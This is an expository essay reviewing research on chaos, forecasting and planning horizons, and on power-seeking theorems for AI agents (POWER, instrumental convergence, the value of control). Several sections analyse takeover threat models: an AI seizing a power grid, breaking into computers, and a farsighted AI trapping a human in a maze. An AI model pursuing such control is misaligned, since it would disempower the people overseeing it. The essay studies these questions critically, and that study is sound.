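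Gwern replied that Heninger had conceded the point, since a boring game can still have an enormous score. He says pinball professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because of fatigue. Someone who badly needed a high score could also cheat, for example by steering a magnetic ball from outside the machine. In his more general counterexample, one action leads into an environment that nobody can predict even a step ahead, and another always earns the highest possible reward. A capable agent will always choose the reward and never has to learn anything about the chaos. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of forecasting an environment has no general relationship to how well an agent can do in it.

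Gwern is right that a limit on forecasting does not automatically limit skill. But the players' method works because a pinball table has places where the ball is predictable and they can score. A wheat farmer has no such option, because the crop has to stand in the weather. The method also involves little control, since the players hold one ball still for a moment and leave the rest of the table as chaotic as before.

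### Human success and economic growth

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that if planning requires prediction, and chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, then people should be unable to plan either, yet they have traveled to the moon. A defender of the argument from chaos could answer that people have already discovered nearly all of the world's predictable structure, leaving little for a superintelligence to find. That is hard to reconcile with continuing scientific progress, such as AI weather models that have produced better forecasts from decades of existing records.

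One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually able people, each working at 100 times normal speed. It would not be omniscient, but it would be vastly more capable than humanity is now. This objection works against the claim that no AI could plan much better than people, but Heninger and Johnson claim less. They think that many tasks leave ample room to exceed human ability and that only some leave little.

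In response to Barak and Edelman, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that a chaotic system stays within bounds, while resources and technology have no upper bound on the scale that matters here. Economic growth and technical progress have continued for a long time without settling into a stable pattern. Barak and Edelman's side replied that such trends are the predictable part of the future, that a fairly simple model captures them best, and that the rest is noise in the long run.

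That reply is more convincing about forecasting growth than about producing it. Anyone can extend a trend line for computing power, but designing a better chip takes exceptional skill, and the advantage can accumulate. If two firms start with the same capital and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 5%, the first will have about four times as much after 30 years. It can do this without forecasting what will happen in any particular year. Chaos could still interrupt the growth, but Barak and Edelman have not shown that small advantages generally disappear over time.

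### Gaining control and keeping it

Suppose an agent cares about the next 50 years but can foresee the effects of its actions for only five. It cannot tell whether seizing a power grid today would make the last 45 years better or worse. Its concern for those years therefore gives it no reason to seize the grid, and it should act like an agent that cares only about the next five. If Barak and Edelman are right about long-range strategy, a long time horizon would give an agent no extra reason to seek control.

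This reasoning applies to an action whose effects spread without further intervention. An agent that kept control of the grid could keep adjusting it, and would need to predict only as far as the next adjustment. Chaos is therefore a greater obstacle to gaining control through a long, complicated plan than to keeping it afterward. If a plan has 20 steps and each has an independent 90% chance of success, the whole plan works about 12% of the time. If the agent can notice failures and retry each failed step once, the figure rises to about 82%. Barak and Edelman's skepticism is most persuasive about elaborate plans that leave no room for such corrections.

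Gaining control need not take long, either. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay suggested that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would choose short plans, such as breaking into as many computers as possible. Barak and Edelman expect people to use short-term AI tools to make important systems much harder to hack. Which side would win depends on the relative strength of attack and defense, a question that chaos theory does little to settle.

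Being able to correct a plan as it unfolds protects it from chaos more than any improvement in forecasting does. But an agent that is good at making corrections has less need to predict the future, and so less reason to spend resources on controlling its environment to make it predictable.

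## The case that adapting is cheaper than controlling

If the wedding couple keep a tent on call, they don't need a six-month forecast, because a shorter one will give them enough time to use it. An agent with a much longer time horizon could do the same for decades, adjusting to each change once it became foreseeable, as long as adjusting took fewer resources than controlling whatever changed.

Adapting is easy to overlook. The economist Kenneth Arrow was a military weather forecaster in the Second World War, and statisticians in his group found that the group's forecasts for the following month were no better than chance. The forecasters asked to stop making them. As Millner and Heyen (2017) retell the story in *Valuing predictability*, the forecasters were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning. Millner and Heyen think the general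 confused being uncertain about the long run with needing to predict it.

### A model of adjusting to change

*Prediction* (Millner and Heyen 2021) models what forecasts are worth at each lead time, meaning how far ahead they reach. At every step the agent chooses a number X, such as a firm's output or a tax rate. The best choice for that step's conditions is θ, and the agent loses ½(X − θ)² for missing it. Changing X adds a loss of ½α times the square of the change, where α sets how heavily changes are penalized. One change of ten units therefore adds ten times as much loss as ten changes of one unit. This assumption favors long-range forecasts, because an agent that sees a change coming should start adjusting early.

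At each step the agent receives a new forecast of θ for every future step. Every forecast made m steps ahead has the same precision, τₘ, which is one divided by the variance of its error. If each step is a day, the agent gets a forecast for Friday with precision τ₄ on Monday and another with precision τ₁ on Thursday.

The best new value of X is a weighted average of the old X and the agent's expectations of θ now and at every later step. If a is the weight on the old X, the weight on the expectation for k steps ahead is (a/α)(aγ)ᵏ. Suppose γ = 0.95 and α = 3, which penalizes changes to X enough that X varies less than a tenth as much as θ does. The agent then puts 58% of the weight on the old X, 19% on current conditions, 11% on expected conditions at the next step and only about 0.05% on those expected ten steps ahead.

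The part of the agent's expected payoff that depends on forecasts is

−(a/2α) Σₜ γᵗ Σₖ (aγ)²ᵏ v(t, k)

where t starts at 1 and k at 0. Here v(t, k) is the variance of the agent's beliefs, when it decides t steps from now, about conditions k steps after that. To find 1/v, one adds the precision of the agent's original beliefs about that moment to the precision of every forecast of it received so far. Early and late forecasts count toward the same sum, so an accurate late forecast can make up for a poor early one.

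A short warning can give the agent most of the benefit of perfect foresight. Suppose the best X jumps by one unit and stays there, with γ and α as before. If the agent learns of the jump only as it happens, it loses a total of 0.64 in catching up. With perfect foresight it loses 0.42. One step of warning achieves 68% of that reduction, and three steps achieve 97%. Raising γ to 0.99 lengthens the time horizon from 20 steps to 100 but increases the loss from an unforeseen jump only to 0.65, because catching up takes just a few steps. Preventing the jump would avoid the whole loss, but it is worthwhile only if the agent loses less by preventing it. A patient agent expects more jumps within its time horizon, though, which affects how much it would give up to end them permanently.

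Millner and Heyen also asked how an agent would divide a fixed total of forecast precision among lead times. With γ = 0.95, it would put most of the total into forecasts one to four steps ahead and very little beyond ten, even if adjustment costs were extremely high. This result depends on the forecasts being good enough to replace one another. If they are all very imprecise, and the agent's own uncertainty grows quickly with lead time, a little extra precision can be worth more at long lead times. For example, if the square of the agent's initial precision falls by 10% per step and α is 3, a small improvement ten steps ahead is worth about 2.4 times as much as the same improvement one step ahead.

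Millner and Heyen applied the model to hurricane tracks, using a discount factor of 0.95 per year, or a time horizon of about 20 years. Between 1970 and 2015, forecast errors fell most at long lead times. But for users who can adjust fairly cheaply (α of 1 or less), much of the added value came from smaller improvements at short lead times. Even when adjustment is costly, they calculate that improvements beyond 96 hours account for less than 15% of the added value. The forecasts end at 120 hours, however, so that figure covers only the last of the five days and is less striking than it may seem.

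### When one step ahead is enough

In some problems, forecasts beyond the next step have no value. In *Renewable resource management with environmental prediction*, Costello, Polasky and Solow (2001) found that the best policy for managing a renewable resource such as a fishery when conditions vary requires a forecast only one period ahead.

Millner and Heyen explain that this is because the payoff is linear in the harvest. Suppose every fish sells for the same price however many the manager catches, and that s fish left in the sea become zG(s) fish next year, where z depends on ocean conditions. Leaving one more fish means catching one fewer today and brings in γzG′(s) fish next year, after discounting. The manager should leave fish until that return falls to one, a calculation that involves only next year's z. The manager doesn't need to consider the year after next yet, because next year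 the manager can catch however many fish exceed the new target. The reasoning fails if the stock falls below the target, because the harvest can't be negative. Costello and colleagues worked out conditions under which the best harvest is always positive.

They also found that a forecast of bad conditions can be a reason to catch more fish now. In the example above, a low z makes the fish left behind less valuable. In a reply, Kennedy and Barbier (2013) showed that the best response can reverse if the environment affects growth differently, and gave South Carolina's white shrimp as an example. The manager may not need to look far ahead, but still has to know how the environment affects the fish's growth.

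The necessary lead time is often longer than one step but much shorter than the time horizon. *How long is long enough?* (2024) defines a "forecast horizon" for energy storage as a planning period long enough that no later price could change the best decision now. If a battery should be empty by midnight whatever tomorrow's prices are, those prices don't affect what it should do this afternoon. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) similarly defines an effective planning horizon, beyond which even perfect information adds no profit. The battery's owner may care about 20 years of profits and still need to look only a short way ahead each day.

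### Planning with a poor model

An agent that has learned its model from limited data has another reason to look less far ahead. *POMRL* found that such an agent does best when it plans with a lower γ than the one that defines its objective. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that a small error at each step can produce an error in the predicted total reward that grows with the square of the planning depth. For example, if a predicted position drifts by a centimeter per step, the errors add up to 55 centimeters over 10 steps and 5,050 over 100. In a chaotic system, the errors grow much faster.

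Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain that short plans help by protecting against overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. If an agent knows its rewards and plans with a discount factor γ of 0, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in every state can look best, barring ties. As the γ used for planning rises, more policies could look best, depending on what the agent believes about the effects of its actions. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can look best once γ is high enough. With more policies to choose from, the agent is more likely to pick one that looks best only because of errors in its model.

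Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments of that size, with a true γ of 0.99. Their agents learned from 5 to 50 short runs. The best planning γ rose with the amount of data but on average stayed below about 0.65, which corresponds to looking fewer than three steps ahead instead of 100. However, random environments are unusually favorable to short plans, because each action leads at random to one of five states and the effects of any choice soon fade.

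Short plans also do well in simulated physical tasks, where actions have more lasting effects. The planner in *HaM-World* (2026) observes the real state after every step and replans. It did best on all four tasks when it looked 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, its scores on three of them were 9% to 86% lower than at its usual setting of six, and planning took three to five times as long.

Accurate short-range prediction does not guarantee good long-range results. In a navigation task in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the model that best predicted the next step was the worst of three at reaching distant goals, though with only three models, other differences between them could explain this. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) finds that planning quality depends on errors in the variables that affect the decision. In one test, noise in a variable that indicated which goal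 was active made the agent fail in 43 of 240 attempts, and the model's total error did not predict which attempts would fail. An agent that does want predictability may therefore need to control only a few variables.

Missing information can shorten the best planning horizon too. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With accurate sensors, the agents with the highest γ, 0.98, did best. With moderate sensor noise, a lower γ could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. They also note that an agent whose actions cannot affect the next state loses nothing by considering only its immediate reward. Planning ahead is useful only to the extent that the agent can influence what happens later.

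A second paper, *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025), separates what an agent can influence from what it cannot. A hospital, for example, controls its beds but not the arrival of patients. The paper's experiment added a safe zone in the middle of the cart's track, worth 0.5 per step, and a high-reward zone to one side, worth 1.25. Agents lost 0.25 everywhere else. In some runs the high-reward zone stayed put, and in others it had a 90% chance of switching sides at every step, but the agents always planned with a model in which it never moved. When the zone did stay put, agents that planned further ahead did better, because they gave up some reward to reach it. But long-range planning could be disastrous when the zone kept switching, and the agents would have done better to stay in the safe zone.

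### Where adapting fails

Adapting works best when an agent can change course. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), based on its interview with Millner, gives farmers as an example of agents who cannot. They choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot switch a few months later, so they need a forecast for the whole season. A farmer who cannot get one has a good reason to control the conditions instead, for example by irrigating.

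Irreversible choices cause more serious trouble. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that can earn 1 per step by taking a greedy action, which also triggers a penalty just beyond the period the agent considers. The paper shows that the agent will always take the greedy action, so its loss can be arbitrarily large.

A fixed prediction horizon can also become less adequate as an agent becomes more patient. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) considers agents with perfect predictions for the next K steps. In the worst case, an agent has to choose between two branches just before it can learn which is better, and it loses on the order of γᴷ/(1−γ) out of a possible 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. With ten-step predictions, the share at risk is about 35% at γ = 0.9 and 90% at γ = 0.99, up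 to a constant factor. The opposite happens in Millner and Heyen's model, where a patient agent can always correct a mistake within a few steps.

Even long-lived investments do not always require foresight. *Which model features matter?* (2020) compares ways of planning Europe's electricity supply to 2050. A planner that optimized each period separately behaved much like one that optimized the whole period at once, both in the base scenario and with higher carbon prices. They diverged when carbon prices rose slowly, with the short-sighted planner using coal to meet 10–20% of demand from 2035 onward. An agent facing such decisions can also pay to stay flexible, as the couple would by putting down a deposit on a tent. This may cost less than improving the forecast or controlling the environment.

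An opponent can exploit the time it takes to adapt. In Millner and Heyen's model, θ changes independently of the agent. Suppose instead that a rival moves θ one unit further in the same direction at every step, and that the agent, with γ = 0.95 and α = 3 again, always expects the latest move to be the last. The agent then loses about 2.4 per move, compared with 0.64 for a single jump, because it never catches up. It could learn to anticipate the pattern, but the rival could then change it, which makes a rival harder to adapt to than the weather.

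Millner and Heyen say that their conclusions apply to individuals and firms, but less to large entities that can affect the uncertainties they face. A town has to take climate change as given and adapt to it, whereas the world as a whole can reduce emissions. A more capable agent is in a position more like the world's, so a model that leaves out control is less useful for predicting what it would do.

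### Ignoring the far future or controlling it

A poor model can lead an agent either to stop planning for the distant future or to try to control its environment so that a simple model becomes accurate. Lefebvre and Durand's agents could do only the first, because they had no way to stop the pay zone from moving.

They would still have had to know that the zone moved. Their model assumed it was stationary, so they would have seen nothing to fix. An agent has a reason to make something predictable only if it recognizes that its predictions are unreliable.

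The best response also depends on what causes the prediction errors. If the agent has too little data, it can collect more, which usually requires fewer resources than taking control, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that it could then plan further ahead. If the system is chaotic, more data help much less, and the choice between adapting and controlling depends on the resources each requires.

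Finally, the benefit of control has to arrive within the period the agent plans for. Holding the pay zone still would give an agent 0.75 more per step than staying in the safe zone, which is worth about 9 in total to an agent planning with γ = 0.92 and 75 to one planning with γ = 0.99. If engineers lower an agent's planning γ to protect it from model errors, they also make it less willing to give up reward now for lasting control, even if its real objective extends much further into the future.

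The planning horizon can vary between states, though. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes agents that learn how inaccurate their model is around each state and adjust their planning depth to match. Such an agent could plan only a short way ahead around an uncontrolled chaotic system, and much further ahead around the same system under reliable control. It could see the long-term benefit of control that an agent with a uniformly short horizon would miss.

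## Does valuing the distant future raise the value of control?

Lasting control should be worth more to an agent that cares about the distant future, because the agent has longer to benefit from it. Some researchers have tried to prove the broader claim that agents with almost any goal tend to seek power over their environment. Their theorems are mostly about the options an agent has, and only some involve a discount factor, so they bear on this question less directly than they may seem to.

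### POWER on a small graph

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives a reward for each state. For a state s, they work out the best discounted total the agent could expect under each of many reward functions, and then average the results:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ, R) − R(s)]

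V is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from s onward, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into a weighted average of future rewards, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do too.

Their main example has eight states. From the starting state, which it can never return to, the agent can shut down, go left or go right. Shutdown is a single state that lasts forever. Left and right each lead through a doorway state into a room with two states. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in either state or move between them. The left-hand room is the same, except that the agent cannot stay in the upper state.

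Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down gets one random reward forever, which averages 1/2, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. In the right-hand room the agent can pick the larger of two random rewards and keep it. That reward averages 2/3, so a state there has a POWER of 2/3. The lower state in the left-hand room has a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), because the agent can collect the upper reward only every other step. This falls from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 7/12 when γ is near 1. The values for shutdown and the right-hand room don't depend on γ.

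Some goals still favor shutting down, such as a goal that rewards only the shutdown state. To determine which action "most" reward functions favor, Turner and colleagues rearrange a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and count how many of the versions favor each action. If one state has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0, there are eight versions. One favors shutting down, three favor going left, three favor going right, and one favors no action because it rewards only the starting state.

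Left and right tie in this vote, and the tie is enough because "most" requires only that going right win at least as many votes as going left. Going right does better for some other reward functions. If the upper state in each room has a reward of 1, for example, an agent can collect it at every step on the right but only at every other step on the left. Going right never loses the vote, whatever the reward function and γ, because the right-hand room contains a copy of everything in the left-hand room and something extra. Whenever a version favors going left, swapping the two sides' rewards gives another version that favors going right.

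### What changes as γ nears 1

These results hold for every γ, but they require one set of options to contain an exact copy of another, which is rare outside small examples. At γ = 1, Turner and colleagues can prove more. The agent then cares only about its long-run average reward, so all that matters is where it ends up. Most reward functions lead it toward larger sets of long-run outcomes and away from any single state that it could never leave. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost ends up at one "game over" screen, whereas a surviving player can still settle into thousands of different patterns. Most reward functions therefore favor survival, even those unrelated to the game's score.

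In the eight-state graph, an agent with γ = 0 considers only the next state, so with random rewards each of the three actions is best a third of the time. As γ approaches 1, a direct calculation shows that shutting down is best about 24% of the time, going left 29% and going right 47%. A long horizon therefore makes shutdown less attractive, but an agent with random goals would still choose it nearly a quarter of the time.

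Another result limits the effect of a long horizon. If an agent can move between two states in a single step, in either direction, the POWER of those states can differ by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.5 at γ = 0.5 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A patient agent has little reason to care which of the two states it is in, because it can soon move to the other, but it has much more reason to avoid states it cannot leave.

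The best action sometimes leads to a state with less POWER. In one environment, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is still best for two-thirds of random reward functions, because the higher-POWER state is a detour for most goals. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they have not proved it.

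### Options without forecasts

The theorems are based on counting the options an agent can reach and do not model forecasting error. The environment may involve chance, but the agent knows the probability of every result of every action and calculates the best policy exactly. Since its forecasts are already as good as possible, it never needs to control anything to improve them.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this can give odd results. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In a similar example, an agent can reach two final states by going left and three by going right, but it can reach two of the three on the right only by finding the correct action among 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ possibilities. The right-hand side has more POWER, but an agent that doesn't know the correct actions can do more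 on the left. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER for limited agents, based on the best policy the agent knows about.

Chaos creates many options that an agent may not know how to use. A small push today could in principle lead a chaotic system to a very different state next month, but the agent would have to know exactly which push to give. Feedback control could make some of these options usable, which would raise POWER for limited agents. This is a plausible connection between seeking power and making the world predictable, but the theorems don't establish it.

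Turner, posting on the Alignment Forum as TurnTrout, agreed with a commenter that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead. His theorems, however, are about agents without that limit. Someone who doesn't know how to reach a distant goal can still tell that money will probably help. Poor foresight may therefore give an agent a reason to seek general-purpose resources, whether or not they make its environment more predictable.

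### Central positions and blocked corridors

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo calculated POWER in small mazes. The agent can stay where it is or move one cell at a time, and each cell has a random reward between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions throughout the maze and lowest at dead ends. At γ = 0.99, the highest values are concentrated in a few cells near the center. A short-sighted agent is about equally well placed at any two junctions with the same number of exits, but a farsighted agent does better at a junction within 7 steps of every cell than at one where some cells are at least 10 steps away. The same pattern appears in an irregular grid of 220 cells.

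These maps only compare cells at the same γ. When γ is close to 0, a junction with three exits has a POWER of about 0.8, because the agent can choose the best of four cells, and a dead end has about 0.67. At γ = 0.99, the POWER of neighboring cells can differ by at most 0.01, so a cell seven steps from the center can be at most 0.07 lower than the center. A patient agent has fewer best positions, but it also loses less for each step it starts away from them.

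In a later post, *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) placed two agents with unrelated goals in a maze of 31 cells. One agent stands for a human and learns the best policy for each of many goals. The other stands for a powerful AI and learns afterward how to respond to each of the human's policies, which no longer change.

Positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. When the agents can share a cell, the correlation between their POWER is −0.54 at γ = 0.1 and −0.32 at γ = 0.99, so the conflict is milder between farsighted agents. When Harris and Suo prohibited sharing a cell, which allows one agent to block the other, the correlation was −0.45 at both values of γ. Blocking reduces the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both are better off keeping their distance, and increases it between farsighted ones.

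At γ = 0.99, the AI has the most POWER when the human is in a dead-end corridor and the AI is close enough to trap it there. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9. But to trap the human, the AI would have to stand at the mouth of the corridor and give up most of its own options. Harris told a reader that the AI prefers to keep its options open in this case, but that being able to trap the human is still valuable to it.

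Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an agent that values control over others because it is farsighted. But trapping the human would not make the human more predictable, because the AI learned against a fixed human policy and could already predict the human's moves. The experiment also measures the average value of positions over many goals rather than the behavior of an agent with a particular goal.

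### Choices that leave less to chance

A decision theory result in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* bears more directly on predictability. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are completely unknown. Sia gives each possible world, or complete way things could turn out, a number for how well it satisfies her desires. Gallow represents our ignorance by drawing each number independently from the same bell curve. Sia values an act by averaging these numbers, weighted by how likely the act makes each world.

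Gallow proves that the less an act leaves to chance, the more likely Sia is to choose it. The value of an act with only one possible outcome is like a single roll of a die, and the value of an act with many is like the average of many rolls. Both average 3.5, but a single roll comes out at 6 one time in six, while the average of ten rolls almost never does. So if Sia picks the highest number, a given single roll is more likely to be picked than a given average. The spread of an act's possible values is proportional to √(p₁² + p₂² + …), where the p's are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. This quantity is 1 for a certain outcome and 1/2 for four equally likely ones.

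An act that leaves little to chance is more likely to be the best one available, but it is also more likely to be the worst, just as a single die roll is more likely to be a 6 or a 1 than the average of several rolls is. So the reason it is more likely to be the best has nothing to do with planning or disliking risk.

The bias is modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses the one that leaves the least to chance 38% of the time and the others 33% and 29% of the time. If one act instead has a certain outcome and nine others each have four equally likely outcomes, she chooses the certain act about 24% of the time and each of the others about 8%. Gallow also proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, so there is no bias when she has only two. This also means that no act can be her favorite more than half the time, because she would have to prefer it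 to every alternative.

The bell curve and the independence of the numbers are both strong assumptions. Under independence, we can't infer anything from Sia's love of one world about her view of another that is almost identical. Most goals we can describe aren't like this. A stamp collector will rate two worlds the same if they differ only in whether it rains next Tuesday, so leaving the rain to chance doesn't make an act less attractive to the collector unless the rain affects the stamps. The result also contains no discount factor, so it provides no reason to think that the bias grows with the agent's time horizon.

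Gallow also assumes that every world includes a record of what Sia did, so she can have desires about the act itself as well as its results. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π may not want to take time off to seize resources first. Gallow defends this assumption by arguing that real decisions are like that.

Gallow thinks the bias gives at best weak support to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. The future might not be more predictable without people in it. Even if it were, a plan to remove them could leave a lot to chance, because its outcome would depend on how they responded. Sia might also leave more to chance by improving her own intelligence, since she wouldn't know what she would choose afterward.

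Gallow finds a similar bias toward choices that allow more choices later, but this is not a bias toward safety either. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Most of her available plans begin with Russian roulette, so if she commits to a plan at the start, she will probably play.

### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

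In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the idea that Gallow doubts. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first, and may even accept some risk to reach it.

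By this standard, a thermostat gives the owner of a hall more power, because the owner can set the hall to 20 °C or 5 °C, or switch off the heating and accept whatever temperature the weather brings. But a free forecast also gives an agent at least as much power as it had without one, because the agent can always ignore it. The argument therefore supports both control and better forecasting, without favoring either. It also applies less clearly once either costs money. If the owner spends money on heating that could have paid for a dance floor, the owner gains a choice of temperatures but loses the option of a dance floor.

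Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first situation, an agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, so that outcome has a probability of 3/12 and the rest have 1/12 each. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 prefers the first situation, where its expected value is 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second, where its expected value is 1/4 rather than 1/9.

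Tarsney's result is more informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which is the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal has reason to seek such power, unless its prospects are already excellent or the downsides of the attempt are too great. In a world with many competing powers, like today's, seeking power is usually risky and rules out other desirable things, such as a quiet life. An agent also cannot have nearly absolute power over outcomes that depend on a chaotic system unless it can control that system.

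### From useful to worth pursuing

Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) uses the similar example of robbing a bank. Thorstad could use the money, but he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that to predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that AI agents want power enough to disempower humanity for it, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful to them.

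Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't show this. The theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues conjecture but don't prove the further step to taking resources from people. Thorstad also questions what the theorems count. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where an agent can move around freely, counting sheep in various ways, but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there, so designers could make agents safe just by telling them about it.

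A sophisticated agent would presumably see that different ways of counting sheep are much alike. Thorstad replies that counting states, in Dreamland or outside it, is then a poor guide to what the agent will do. Gallow's independence assumption has a similar weakness. Both methods treat a difference between states as important even if hardly any realistic goal would depend on it. Having more options matters when they differ in ways that affect the agent's goals, as they do when an agent chooses between staying operational and shutting down in the middle of a task.

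Thorstad's other main objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards tells us little about the agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives those two acts would reverse his preference, but that doesn't show he could easily have ended up with the reversed one. Likewise, developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random. This is a good objection to predicting the goals of trained systems by counting rearrangements. It is less reassuring if training produces unintended goals. Tarsney also remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

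Thorstad also reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. An answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do while working toward a goal.

Turner has become critical of how people use the theorems. In May 2023 he added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thinks the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. Developers use rewards to adjust a system during training, and the system does not necessarily end up trying to maximize them.

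Turner recommended follow-up work that treats reward functions more realistically. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumptions that the agent sees everything and chooses perfectly. They find that a tendency to seek power requires only that the decision-making process be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting, such as its goal, can redirect it toward different outcomes. This answers the objection that real agents are not optimal, but not Thorstad's point that the goals we give to AI systems are far from a random sample.

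These criticisms apply to predictions about agents whose goals we don't know. If we know what an agent wants, and how much it would gain and lose by taking control, we can work out whether the gains outweigh the losses without counting other possible goals.

### The price of control

The following model is this reference's own. Let x(t) be how far a system is from where the agent wants it at step t. The system changes according to

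x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here u(t) is the agent's push and w(t) is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance σ². The system starts on target, and the agent loses x² at each step. If a = 1.1, a deviation grows by 10% per step unless the agent corrects it.

Suppose first that the agent loses nothing by pushing. It can set u(t) = −a·x(t), which cancels the existing deviation and leaves only the latest disturbance, so it loses σ² per step on average. If the agent does nothing, old disturbances keep growing, and the average loss at step t is σ²(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a²⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾). The discounted total of these losses is 1/(1 − γa²) times the total with control, as long as γa² is less than 1. With a = 1.1, this ratio is about 2.5 at γ = 0.5 and 31 at γ = 0.8. When γ is about 0.83 or higher, the total loss without control is infinite.

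Forecast errors show the same contrast. Without control, the typical error grows from about 5σ ten steps ahead to 256σ fifty steps ahead, but with perfect control it stays at σ however far ahead the agent looks.

The infinite loss depends on deviations growing forever. A chaotic system stays within bounds, so the loss per period levels off once the system could be anywhere in its usual range. In Hübler and Pines's simulation, for example, the uncontrolled logistic map at p = 4 has a long-run variance of 1/8. An agent that wants to keep y at 0.5 loses about 0.125 per step if it does nothing, and about 0.00004 if it controls the map successfully. The difference per step is large but does not increase with the agent's time horizon.

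Let D be the amount that control saves per period, starting in the next period. If the agent pays once and the control then lasts forever, it is worth paying up to

D(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = Dγ/(1 − γ)

That is 9D at γ = 0.9 and 99D at γ = 0.99. The same formula applies to the eight-state graph, where the right-hand room is better than shutdown by 1/6 per step at any γ. The total advantage is 1.5 at γ = 0.9 and 16.5 at γ = 0.99.

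If the agent instead loses c in every period in which control saves it D, control is worthwhile only if c is less than D. This holds whatever the value of γ, so the test is the same for a horizon of two steps as for a horizon of a thousand. Suppose that the agent controlling the logistic map also loses k times the square of each push. Holding y at 0.5 takes a push of −0.5 at every step, so the agent loses 0.25k each time, and control is worthwhile only if k is less than about one-half.

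Patience does matter when the sacrifices start before the benefits. If the agent gives up c per period from the next period onward, but avoids losing D per period only from 20 periods after that, control is worthwhile only if c is less than γ²⁰D. That threshold is about 0.12D at γ = 0.9 and 0.82D at γ = 0.99.

Control may also be temporary. If it has a 10% chance of failing permanently after each period, it lasts ten periods on average, and the agent should give up at most Dγ/(1 − 0.9γ) to get it.

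| γ | Uncontrolled loss ÷ controlled loss in the unbounded model (a = 1.1) | Highest price for permanent control | Highest price for control that lasts ten periods on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1D | 0.9D |
| 0.8 | 31 | 4D | 2.9D |
| 0.9 | infinite | 9D | 4.7D |
| 0.99 | infinite | 99D | 9.1D |

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes permanent control 11 times as valuable but less than doubles the value of control that lasts ten periods. A long horizon therefore favors durable control, such as a dam, over control that an agent has to keep renewing. Shortening an AI system's horizon doesn't change how it should weigh the resources it uses each period to maintain control.

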